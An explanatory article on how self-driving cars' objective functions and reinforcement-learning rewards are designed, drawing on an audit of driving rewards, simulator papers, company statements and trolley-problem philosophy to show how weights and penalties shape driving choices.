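# What should a self-driving car optimise? Objective functions, trolley dilemmas and the dispute over reward

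## What is a driving system's objective function?

A self-driving car chooses its next move by scoring the moves open to it and comparing the scores. The objective function is the rule that produces the score. Engineers build or train the system to make that score as high as possible, so anything the rule leaves out has no influence on how the car drives. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers became interested in such rules mainly because of imagined emergencies in which every option hurts someone, but the car applies the rule in ordinary driving too.

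A car that comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road can squeeze past at once, swing wide across the centre line, or hang back until the road opens out. Swinging wide gives the cyclist more room but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Hanging back delays the passengers and the drivers behind them. No option is best on every count, so any choice the car makes in effect sets how many seconds of delay a given reduction in danger is worth, whether or not anyone wrote that figure down.

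Noronha and Oh (2026) studied this manoeuvre in *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning*, using recorded encounters from Ann Arbor, Michigan. On 60 test trajectories, their system took 233 seconds, and 31.6% of the situations it passed through counted as unsafe. An earlier method took 199 seconds, with 36.8% unsafe. The human drivers did worse on both measures, at 253 seconds and 39%. Nobody hit a cyclist. Judging which of the two programs drives better requires deciding how much extra time a reduction in unsafe situations is worth. The definition of "unsafe" is also a choice. Here, a situation counts as unsafe if the worst move the model allows the cyclist would cause a collision however well the car responded, so the human drivers could be in unsafe situations 39% of the time without hitting anyone.

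### States, actions and scores

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. The *state* is the situation at one moment. In Noronha and Oh's safety calculation, it consisted of three numbers: the distance ahead to the cyclist, how fast that distance was changing, and the sideways gap. An *action* is what the car does next. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA. Some of the systems in those papers output raw throttle and steering commands, while others choose between whole manoeuvres. A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that picks an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the car's path and speeds over a period of time.

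The *reward* is the score for one step of driving. A *cost* is the same thing with the sign reversed: people who write planners like to make costs small, people in reinforcement learning like to make rewards large, and the mathematics does not care. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the total score of a trip as

$$G(\tau)=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_{T-1},\qquad r_t=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

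Here τ (tau) is the trajectory, set out as a sequence of T states with an action between each state and the next. The letter t numbers the steps, s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action the car takes there, and s_{t+1} is the state that follows. R is the rule that turns those three things into r_t, the reward for that step, and the first equation adds up the rewards of all the steps. G is therefore one number for one trip. (Many learning algorithms also shrink later rewards a little at each step, so that the near future counts for more.)

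One policy can produce many different trips, because the cyclist may wobble or a van may come round the bend. To score the policy itself, Knox and colleagues take an average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,D}\,[\,G(\tau)\,]$$

π (pi) is the policy, and D is the range of starting situations, with the probability of each. 𝔼 means expected value, which is the average of G over all the trips that could result, weighted by their probability.

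The penalty assigned to a crash can change what the car does. Suppose that passing a cyclist early earns 10 points in 999 trips out of 1,000 and ends in a crash on the remaining one, while waiting earns 4 points every time. If a crash scores minus 5,000, passing early has an expected score of 4.99, so the car passes. If only the crash score changes, to minus 6,000, the expected score drops to 3.99 and the car waits. The distribution of starting situations, D, also matters, because if hardly any of them contain a cyclist, a policy can treat cyclists badly and still have an excellent J.

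### Where the objective sits

In a classical planner, the objective is a cost function that runs on board the car. The planner generates candidate trajectories, calculates a cost for each and chooses the one with the lowest. *AutonoVi* (2017), for example, first rules out options that would lead to a collision, then adds up costs for straying from the route, discomfort, awkward lane changes and passing close to others. The proximity cost falls with distance and is larger for pedestrians and bicycles than for vehicles, so the car gives them more room. Somebody chose how much larger, and anyone with access to the code can find that number and change it to make the car behave differently.

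Reinforcement learning uses the objective during training. A policy drives the car, usually in a simulator, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards actions that earned more reward. The reward in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026), for example, includes an efficiency term that runs from −1 at the bottom of the speed range to +1 at the top, and a comfort term that subtracts points for sudden changes in acceleration or steering. After training, the car follows the learned policy and no longer needs the reward, so a designer who wants to change the reward has to train the policy again.

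The objective of a system that learns by imitation is to resemble the drivers it learns from. Developers show it recordings of people driving, and training adjusts the policy to make those people's actions as probable as possible. Whatever gap they left the cyclist becomes the correct gap, which is a drawback if, as Noronha and Oh believe, human drivers often pass cyclists too aggressively. The choice of recordings therefore shapes the system's driving much as weights do in a planner. For part of the training data behind *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, human annotators first removed clips that showed illegal or unsafe driving, so the filter was effectively part of the objective.

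Pure imitation also has a practical weakness, because good drivers provide few examples of accidents. The newsletter Understanding AI describes two ways that researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, addressed this. In 2019 they altered human driving data so that a simulated car ran off the road or crashed, and trained a model to avoid both. In 2022 they added penalties for trajectories that came uncomfortably close to other vehicles.

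*Alpamayo-R1* combines the methods and, unusually, publishes its formula. The model learns first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. Part of the reward measures the quality of the planned trajectory using three weighted terms: how far it is from the human expert's, whether it hits anything, and how jerky it is. The collision term records only whether a collision happens, so it treats scraping a parked van the same as hitting a cyclist at speed. The car may still take extra care around cyclists, but only because it learned to from recordings of expert drivers who did.

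### Weights, limits and rankings

When an objective contains more than one consideration, the designer must decide how to combine them. A *weighted sum* multiplies each consideration by a number, its *weight*, and adds the results. A *hard constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet, even if meeting it makes the plan worse in other respects. A *strict priority* ranks the considerations and uses a lower one only to choose between plans that tie on all the higher ones.

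These can rank the same two trajectories differently. Suppose trajectory A passes the cyclist now, with a gap of 1.5 metres and a delay of 3 seconds, while trajectory B waits for a wider stretch and passes with a gap of 1.8 metres and a delay of 20 seconds. If the designer regards 2 metres as ample, A falls short by 0.5 metres and B by 0.2. The figures are invented, but a planner would do the same arithmetic.

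| Rule | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, a missing metre costs 40 seconds | 20 + 3 = 23 | 8 + 20 = 28 | A |
| Weighted sum, a missing metre costs 100 seconds | 50 + 3 = 53 | 20 + 20 = 40 | B |
| Hard constraint of 1.5 metres, then least delay | allowed | allowed | A |
| Hard constraint of 1.6 metres, then least delay | ruled out | allowed | B |
| Hard constraint of 2 metres, then least delay | ruled out | ruled out | neither |
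| Strict priority, gap first and delay second | 0.5 short | 0.2 short | B |

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one term can offset a loss on any other, and here the choice flips at about 57 seconds per metre. This makes trade-offs easy to tune, but it also means that enough saved time can always outweigh some added danger.

A hard constraint stops that trade at the limit, but it doesn't distinguish between plans on the same side of the limit. If the minimum gap is 1.5 metres, a plan that leaves 1.49 fails, and a plan that leaves more than 1.5 gets no credit for the extra room. A hard constraint can also leave the car with no permitted plan. This is harmless behind a cyclist, because the car can stay where it is, though Noronha and Oh warn that a car which avoids collisions above all else may never reach its destination. But if something suddenly appears in the lane when the car is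 moving at speed, the car has to act. Engineers commonly deal with this by turning the broken constraint into a very large penalty, which brings weights back in when the stakes are highest.

The constraint in the overtaking paper is looser. Safety is a separate cost, based partly on collisions and a running estimate of risk, and training must keep it under a limit over the long run. A policy can meet that limit and still do something dangerous on a particular drive.

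Strict priority has the opposite problem to the weighted sum. If gap comes first, B wins even when it offers only one extra centimetre and takes ten minutes longer. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built at the self-driving company nuTonomy that softens this. Its clearance rule measures only how far a path falls short of a threshold, so two paths that both meet the threshold are tied and the next rule decides. A hard constraint would forbid any path that breaks it, but these rules measure how badly a path breaks them, so there is always a least bad path. In one test the car had to get round a stationary vehicle. With clearance ranked above lane keeping, it crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With only that ranking reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed closer. The company's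 production code had about 15 rules at the time, and Censi and colleagues guessed that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### What the companies say, and what they leave out

Deployed systems now combine most of these elements. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates the car's trajectories. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers to train this model, but now uses mostly the cars' own driverless miles. In simulation, the model also receives rewards and penalties for its actions. Waymo uses a second model, the Critic, to identify poor driving. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), also from Waymo, adds that the Critic covers safety, traffic law, smooth turning and comfortable braking. On the road, a separate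 layer checks every proposed trajectory against traffic laws and hard physical limits, and acts as a backstop if the plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.

The two posts describe the machinery in some detail but reveal almost nothing about the objective. Neither lists the terms of the reward or their weights. A reader can't learn how the Critic weights comfort against another 20 centimetres of room beside a cyclist, or what the checking layer does if every available trajectory breaks a limit. Censi and colleagues likewise warn in a footnote that their examples are not the precise specification nuTonomy used.

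Tesla holds that nobody could write such a list well. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's AI team, said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that "codifying human values is really difficult". He gave the example of braking, which is smooth but slow if done early and quick but unpleasant if done late, with the right balance depending on speed and situation. Another example was a large puddle. Cars should normally keep out of the oncoming lane, but going round the puddle makes sense if the road ahead is visibly empty. A strict priority for staying in lane would send the car through the water every time. A weighted sum could handle this, but only with terms for visibility, oncoming traffic and the depth of the puddle, and the next unusual situation would need more terms. Tesla therefore trains one large network on driving from its customers' cars. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains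 why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as saying that the network picks up "values that are aligned with what humans value" from this training.

The puddle is a good argument against short lists of rules, but it gives much weaker support to the claim about values. People do not always drive in ways they would defend afterwards, and Tesla does not copy everything they do. Its engineers select the interesting moments from a fleet that could supply 500 years of driving a day. In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy described the network as learning the action that "the human took or whatever optimized the reward", so training involves a reward as well as imitation. He has said little about what that reward contains, beyond the idea of letting a simulated car drive and checking that it hits nothing for a very long time.

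Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, thinks it absurd to assign a moral duty to the car, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives. The gap a car leaves a cyclist trades the cyclist's safety against someone else's time, and the cyclist had no say in how the two were weighed. An algorithm can find the policy that scores highest under a given objective, but better optimisation won't settle the moral question of whether that objective treats the cyclist fairly.

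## Why is "arrive safely" not a complete objective?

The obvious objective for a self-driving car is to reach the destination without crashing, and researchers have trained simulated cars on almost exactly that. Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross intersections by giving it +1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, to discourage delay. These values look sensible, since the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for success and the penalty for time is small.

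Those numbers also fix how many successful crossings make up for a crash, and few people would guess the answer by looking at them. Knox and colleagues worked it out by comparing three trips. In one the car gets across, which they assumed takes 4 seconds. In another it crashes halfway. In the third it stays where it is until the exercise ends after 20 seconds. The total scores are:

- crossing safely: 1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.8
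- staying put: −(100 × 0.01) = −1
- crashing halfway: −10 − (10 × 0.01) = −10.1

That is the right order. But suppose the car attempts the crossing many times and succeeds in a proportion p of them. On average, attempting it scores the same as staying put when

$$0.8p-10.1(1-p)=-1$$

which gives p ≈ 0.835, or about 5.1 successes for every crash. (If a crossing takes 5 seconds, the scores become 0.75 and −10.125, and the answer is 5.2.) Under this reward, a car that crashes on every seventh crossing does better than one that refuses to go.

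The time limit affects the answer too. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where something blocks the view. Staying put then loses 3 points instead of 1, so attempting the crossing scores better with only 1.9 successes per crash. With the longer limit, the car can crash nearly three times as often per success and still score better than by staying put, at the intersections where it can see least.

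### Nineteen papers and a drunk teenager

The calculation comes from an audit that Knox and colleagues at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, then added some from respected driving venues, for a total of 19. They examined ten closely and had to write to the researchers for details, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, its discounting, the conditions that end a trip and the length of a time step.

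Driving could be compared with staying parked under nine of the ten rewards; in the tenth, a collision appears to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. The two that got this right were Isele's and that of a system called LeTS-Drive. LeTS-Drive's was the strictest of the nine, but even under it, driving scored higher than parking as long as the car crashed no more than about once per kilometre.

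Knox and colleagues used drunk teenage drivers as a human benchmark. They took the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to account for a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. By their estimate, a drunk teenager drives about 2,000 times as far between crashes as the strictest reward requires. Isele's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to roughly 180,000 to require driving as safe as the teenager's.

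The comparison is rough. One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road standards. Crossing an intersection is harder than driving an average stretch of road, and a simulator counts scrapes that no one would report to the police. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

A better defence of small penalties is that they help the car to learn. At the start of training the car crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is large enough, the best policy the algorithm can find is to stay still. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but how bad a crash is shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

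The comparisons with a parked car make up two of the eight checks in the audit:

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, not for its results | 13 of 19 papers, arguably 15 |
| Order of preference | A trip that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Tolerance of risk | Driving outscores parking at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
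| Loopholes | A trained policy keeps doing something bad that earns points | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no term | 10 of 10 rewards |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial and error | Researchers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
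| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

In the 2021 version, Knox and colleagues treated the first four as faults and the rest as warnings. By 2023 they had reclassified missing outcomes as a fault.

### What a crash cost in CARLA

One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash appeared in *CARLA* (2017), the paper in which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the simulator of that name. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for each step is

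$$r_t=m_t+0.05\,\Delta v_t-0.00002\,\Delta c_t-2\,(\Delta s_t+\Delta o_t)$$

Here m is how many metres closer the car got to its goal during the step, so each metre of progress earns one point. (The paper measures this distance in kilometres and multiplies it by 1,000.) Δ (delta) means the change since the previous step. The speed, v, is in kilometres per hour, c is collision damage, and s and o are the fractions of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane.

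The weight on damage looks very small, but how small depends on the units of c, which the paper doesn't give. Knox and colleagues take c to run from 0 to 1. In that case, wrecking the car lowers the score by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 501 by their calculation, a completed one scores 1,003, and a parked car scores 0.

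The simulator's documentation suggests a different reading. CARLA's *Measurements* page defines collision intensity as accumulated impulse, a measure of how hard two objects strike each other, in kilogram-metres per second. A 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops receives an impulse of 25,000, so the crash subtracts half a point, the reward for 50 centimetres of progress. Those units date from version 0.8.0, and the 2017 paper may have used others. If the older software worked in centimetres, the same crash would subtract 50 points. Half a kilometre of progress adds 500, so driving that far and then crashing would still score much higher than staying parked.

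Impulse is also a poor measure of harm. Knocking down a 70 kg pedestrian at 60 km/h takes an impulse of about 1,200 kg·m/s, far less than hitting the wall. In the documented units, the penalty would cancel the reward for about two centimetres of progress. Dosovitskiy and colleagues nevertheless suggested that a "large negative reward" might explain why their reinforcement-learning car hit pedestrians less often than its rivals did. The published formula contains no such reward. According to Knox and colleagues, a collision ended the trip, so the car lost all the points still to come. That was probably the biggest deterrent, but it applied equally to walls, and in the training town the car hit a stationary object every 0.42 kilometres on average, compared with every 17.8 kilometres for pedestrians.

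The reward is not the only plausible cause of the car's poor driving. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also suggested others, including how sensitive reinforcement learning is to its settings. Researchers could distinguish a bad reward from a failure to learn by reporting the trained policy's total score. Bad driving despite a high score suggests that the reward is at fault, while a low score may mean that the policy did not learn. Most of the closely examined papers that used shaping reported other measures instead.

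The pavement term has another odd property. It charges 2 points when the car moves fully on to the pavement and pays them back when it leaves. Over a whole trip only the starting and final positions count, so a car can drive 100 metres along the pavement, rejoin the road and lose nothing. (With discounting, it loses a little.)

### Rewards for looking like a good driver

A car that gets points only on arrival receives very little guidance along the way, so designers often add *shaping rewards*, extra points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Knox and colleagues found papers that rewarded the car for overtaking, and others that penalised it for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on.

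These habits are usually good, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the reward fell as the car moved away from the middle of the track, and the researchers noted that their cars stayed in the middle even when a faster line was available. This was the mild loophole in the audit. Shaping can also speed up training while lowering the quality of the best driving it can produce, so a researcher who watches only the early progress will think it helped.

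One safe way to shape the reward is to add an amount when the car enters a promising situation and subtract the same amount when it leaves, so that the two cancel over the trip and the ranking of policies stays the same. CARLA's pavement term has roughly this form, so the penalty for driving onto a pavement is roughly cancelled when the car leaves it. That would be fine if the term were only a hint, but driving on a pavement endangers people even if the car leaves it afterwards. Designers therefore need to decide which terms are hints and which measure real outcomes. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping, and none of them made this distinction explicitly.

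### What counts as arriving

Knox and colleagues listed eight things a driving objective should cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. All ten rewards left out at least one. A reward without a term for comfort, for example, doesn't penalise the discomfort of hard braking that saves a second.

Even progress is difficult to define. One measure is the fraction of the route completed. Knox and colleagues compare two taxi services. One always stops exactly halfway. The other cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both have an average progress of 0.5, but they would much rather use the service that cancels, since a passenger who is still at home can make other plans. Counting only arrivals would fix this example, but then being dropped a short walk from the door would score the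 same as never leaving. How much the passenger loses also depends on information the car doesn't have, such as whether a trip to the chemist is for urgent medicine or a snack.

The law and the passengers' experience are no easier to quantify. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there's no obvious way to weigh these against each other. A driver who brakes late but safely may still frighten passengers. A designer could ask passengers to rate each trip or track whether they book again, but these measure different things.

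Adding terms risks double counting. Suppose one term penalises collisions and another repair bills. Both include damage to the car, so a dented bumper is counted twice, but an injured cyclist only once. Neither term can be deleted entirely, because the collision term also covers harm to other people and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the last. The remaining terms still need weights, unless the designer can express them all in one unit, such as money.

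### Tuning until it drives

All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had chosen the weights by trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched it drive, then changed the weights or terms and retrained until they were satisfied.

Tuning the reward through trial runs is a reasonable way to get a car to drive in a simulator, but it makes the weights hard to interpret. A collision weight of 10 may mean only that 10 worked with a particular algorithm, map and amount of training. The final training run is often longer than the trial runs, so it may expose a flaw that they were too short to reveal. The method also biases comparisons between algorithms, because the reward suits whichever one the researchers used while tuning it.

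Knox and colleagues accept some such adjustments. Designers can tune a separate shaping reward, which is only there to help the car learn. They can also correct the reward when a trained car reveals something they forgot to value. If a car brakes so hard that passengers would hate it, the objective should include a term for comfort, whichever algorithm is used next. When the journal version was published, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of tuning by trial and error, though they suspected that it was the usual method well beyond driving.

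### Multiplying instead of adding

Reward terms for collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre were still among the most common in the CARLA papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed in 2025. Other work has changed the form of the reward.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) began with the reward from Roach, a popular earlier system, which rewards the car for matching a target speed, position and direction set by hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. Lights in the CARLA simulator stay red much longer than they stay green. Early in training, the car sometimes learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red. In many training runs it eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down when approaching a green light.

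The replacement has one source of points, the percentage of the route that the car completes:

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route completed during step t. Each factor p equals 1 when the car drives well and less than 1 when it, for instance, speeds, so bad driving earns less for the same distance. A collision or red-light violation ends the trip and subtracts a further T = 1 point. The whole route is worth at most 100 points, so the car gains nothing by waiting at a light. The reward also omits the target speeds and positions, which removes much of the shaping.

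The new reward gives the car less guidance, and at first it trained a worse driver. Jaeger and colleagues measured this with CARLA's driving score, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. When the algorithm learned from batches of 256 examples, the car scored 34 with Roach's reward and 21 with the new one. With batches of 1,024, the score with the new reward rose to 38, while the score with Roach's fell to 2 because the larger batches left the car stuck in a habit of not driving on many routes. Larger batches make it practical to train on much more data, and with 300 million examples the car trained on the new reward scored 64. A rule-based planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored 73.

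CaRL's reward still fails the audit's simplest test, because it ranks a crash halfway above staying parked. Leaving discounting aside, the crash scores 50 − 1 = 49 and the parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the extra 1-point penalty small so that a car early in training would not lose points by setting off. The main deterrent is the loss of points for the rest of the route, which shrinks as the trip goes on. A car that crashes at the start loses about 101 points, but one that crashes with 1% of the route left loses only 2.

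Yet the trained car hit pedestrians at a rate of 0.01, against 0.45 for Roach, and other vehicles at 0.36, against 2.42. It had 30 times as much training data, so the reward doesn't explain the whole difference, but the result shows that a reward can fail the parked-car test and still produce fairly careful driving. A car that drives competently can usually finish the trip, and finishing scores more than crashing. The test matters most when the car can't drive safely and ought to refuse, as people sometimes do in severe weather. CaRL's reward gives it no reason to refuse, because every trip scores at least as well as staying parked, unless the car crashes in the first 1% of the route.

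In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) also multiply progress by factors such as lane position, speed and comfort, but they penalise a crash by more than the lost progress. They score driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds. A collision replaces the whole chunk's score with −5 and cancels all credit for what would have come later. Standing still scores 0, so a chunk with a crash scores less than one in which the car doesn't move. However, the car keeps its points from earlier chunks, so a longer trip that ends in a crash can still score higher than staying parked.

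The audit's break-even calculation assumes that full progress earns 1 point per step of a tenth of a second, and that each later step counts 1% less than the one before. Driving on perfectly for ever is then worth 100 points, while waiting for one 3.2-second chunk and then driving perfectly is worth 72.5. If a crash scores −5, going now beats waiting unless the chance of a crash is above about 26%. This is largely because the discounting is so heavy that a 3.2-second delay loses more than a quarter of the points the car could ever earn. Selim and colleagues, who have driven a full-size truck with their policy on a snow-covered test track, also train it to stay close to recorded human driving. That should keep it from taking such risks, but the caution would then come from the imitation rather than the reward.

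### Weights that change from car to car

Another approach, from a system called GigaFlow, keeps the weighted sum but varies the weights. GigaFlow learns by *self-play*, in which one policy drives all the cars in a simulation and so practises against copies of itself. According to *CounterPlay* (2026), it covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres this way, with each car given its own randomly chosen weights. The policy receives each car's weights as input and learns to drive in the style that suits them.

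An engineer can then change the car's style without training it again. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a policy trained with random weights on its reward terms for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, then run with a single "careful-driver" combination. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues vary ten weights and use three settings of one policy to produce aggressive, normal and cautious traffic.

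This removes some of the difficulty of trial and error. With fixed weights, a researcher can't easily tell whether a retrained car changed because of the new weights or because of chance differences in training. Now the researcher can test the same policy on the same street under several settings. Somebody still has to decide which setting is careful enough, though, and the method doesn't guarantee that the careful setting would pass the audit's test of risk.

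Varying the weights also cannot fix a reward term that is missing or badly written. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in the GigaFlow style on a map of a real city. Varying the weights produced the intended range of driving styles, but the cars exploited a loophole at traffic lights, and no setting of the existing weights could give them an incentive to stop at stop signs.

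Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy to reach the goal, hit nothing and stay on the road, an objective very close to "arrive safely". They report that the reward needs almost no tuning but leaves out comfort and lane keeping. They therefore use the policy as a backup. A rule-based planner proposes 15 trajectories and drives the best one, and the learned policy takes over only if all 15 would crash, leave the road or make no progress. On 1,000 difficult scenes with standard simulated traffic, the rule-based planner scored 24 out of 100, the learned policy 45 and the combination 57.

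Part of that gain comes from how they define the score. A trip earns nothing if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach the goal. Otherwise the score is a weighted sum: 50% for alignment with the lane, 30% for staying near its centre and 20% for comfort. Nothing in the learned policy's training encouraged any of these, so a planner that follows lanes was likely to help. A car that never sets off also scores 0, so a policy that crashes on nine trips out of ten but completes the tenth scores better than one that stays parked.

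## What does a trolley case test in an objective function?

The rewards described so far went wrong because they left out things that happen on a trip, such as crashes and hard braking, or gave them badly wrong weights. Philosophers use trolley cases to ask whether an objective also needs to depend on how a harm comes about. A *trolley case* is an imagined emergency in which every available action harms someone and the outcomes are known. The useful ones come in pairs, with the same number of deaths in both cases, but most people judge the two cases differently.

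Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, follows the philosopher Frances Kamm in using "the trolley problem" to mean the puzzle behind these pairs, which is why some people, using some methods, may kill a few to save many, while other people using other methods may not. A reward that counts only deaths gives both cases in a pair the same scores. If people are right to judge them differently, the reward is missing a term, and the cases give some clues about what it should measure, even if no car ever meets such an emergency.

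### The driver, the judge and the bystander

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) introduced the original trolley case, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer onto one of two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the chosen track will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent person and having that person executed. In both cases one person would die to save five, but Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, and expected most readers to be appalled if the judge framed someone innocent.

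The *doctrine of double effect*, which Catholic moralists use, offers an explanation. It separates what people intend, as a goal or as a means to one, from what they merely foresee, and holds that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend. The driver foresees the man's death but does not need it. If the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall, the driver would not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". The judge needs a death, and would have to arrange another hanging if the first failed.

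Foot had once found this convincing, but came to think a different distinction explained the cases better. She separated *negative duties*, which are duties not to injure people, from *positive duties*, which are duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stronger. The driver will injure somebody on either track, so two negative duties conflict and the driver should do the least injury. The judge would be injuring one person to help others. Foot's distinction and double effect lead to different answers in another of her cases. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. Making the gas seems wrong, but double effect gives no reason to stop because nobody intends the sixth patient's death.

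Judith Jarvis Thomson then gave the choice to someone other than the driver. In a 1976 version, quoted in the course notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, the driver dies of shock and a passenger can turn the trolley. In the better-known version, from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the driver faints and a bystander can throw a switch. A bystander who throws the switch kills one person, while one who does nothing only fails to save five. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it was permissible to throw it.

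The reason can't be that five lives always outweigh one. Thomson also imagined standing on a footbridge beside a man heavy enough to stop the trolley if pushed in front of it, and everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong. Thomson proposed that people may redirect a threat from five people to one if the way they do it doesn't itself violate the one person's rights. Turning a trolley onto another track violates nobody's rights, but shoving a man off a bridge violates his, even if he lands unhurt. The hospital fails this test because its fumes are a new threat, although Thomson would allow it to deflect fumes already drifting towards five patients into a room with one. Thomson admitted that it wasn't clear why redirecting threats, and nothing else, should be exempt.

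The table compares four rules. In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so a diverted trolley would still reach them if the body of the one man on the side track didn't stop it.

| May one person die so that five live? | Fewest deaths | Double effect | Negative duties first | Redirecting a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers towards one | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bystander throws the switch | yes | yes | no | yes |
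| Bystander throws the switch, loop track | yes | no | no | yes |
| Hospital makes the gas | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | yes | no | no | no |

Only the driver's case gets the same answer from all four rules. (The answers for double effect follow the usual reading. A determined defender could say that the push aims only at stopping the trolley, and that the man's death is a side effect. Foot thought this sort of argument ridiculous, but admitted that it's hard to say where to draw the line.)

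In 2008 Thomson abandoned her view that a bystander may turn the trolley onto one person to save five. Shaver (2011) sets out her new argument in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*. It starts with a case where the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality doesn't require that sacrifice, but if he won't make it, he may not impose it on someone else. When he lacks that option, a bystander who would have refused to die still can't "decently regard himself as entitled" to make another person die. Even if he would have agreed to die, he would be killing someone who hasn't consented. Thomson concludes that the bystander must let the five die, so there is no longer a puzzle about why he may turn the trolley but may not push a man off the footbridge.

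Shaver is unconvinced, and the objection seems a good one. Someone too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives should still blacken a stranger's toenail if that would save the five. Five deaths are more serious than hypocrisy, and people with bad characters can still do the right thing.

### Putting a price on redirection

With a reward of minus the number of deaths, going straight scores −5 and swerving scores −1, so the car swerves. A designer who thinks that redirecting harm is worse than letting it happen can add a penalty, C, for each death the car redirects onto someone who would otherwise have been safe:

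$$\text{score}=-(\text{all deaths})-C\times(\text{redirected deaths})$$

Going straight still scores −5, but swerving now scores −1 − C. The car swerves if C is below 4, and the options tie if C is exactly 4.

A finite C makes a redirected death count as much as 1 + C other deaths. If C is 0, it makes no difference whether a death was redirected. If C is 9, the car will redirect harm onto one person to save eleven but not to save nine. This treats the moral ban on redirecting harm as serious but not absolute, since enough lives can outweigh it, though neither Foot nor Thomson says how many.

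The form of the penalty also matters. The formula adds C for each redirected death, but a designer could instead add it once per manoeuvre. With C at 3, the car swerves from five people towards one under either version. If the choice is between ten people and four, the total for going straight is 10. The total for swerving is 7 if C is added once, so the car swerves, and 16 if C is added for each death, so it goes straight. A designer who tested only the original case would not notice this difference.

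C alone also can't separate the switch from the footbridge, because both actions make the trolley kill someone who was safe. Thomson discusses a test that could: would the plan still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted? It would at the switch but not on the footbridge, where the plan depends on the man's body. A driving system could run this test by deleting a person from its simulation and checking whether the plan still works, and a designer could attach a larger penalty to plans that fail.

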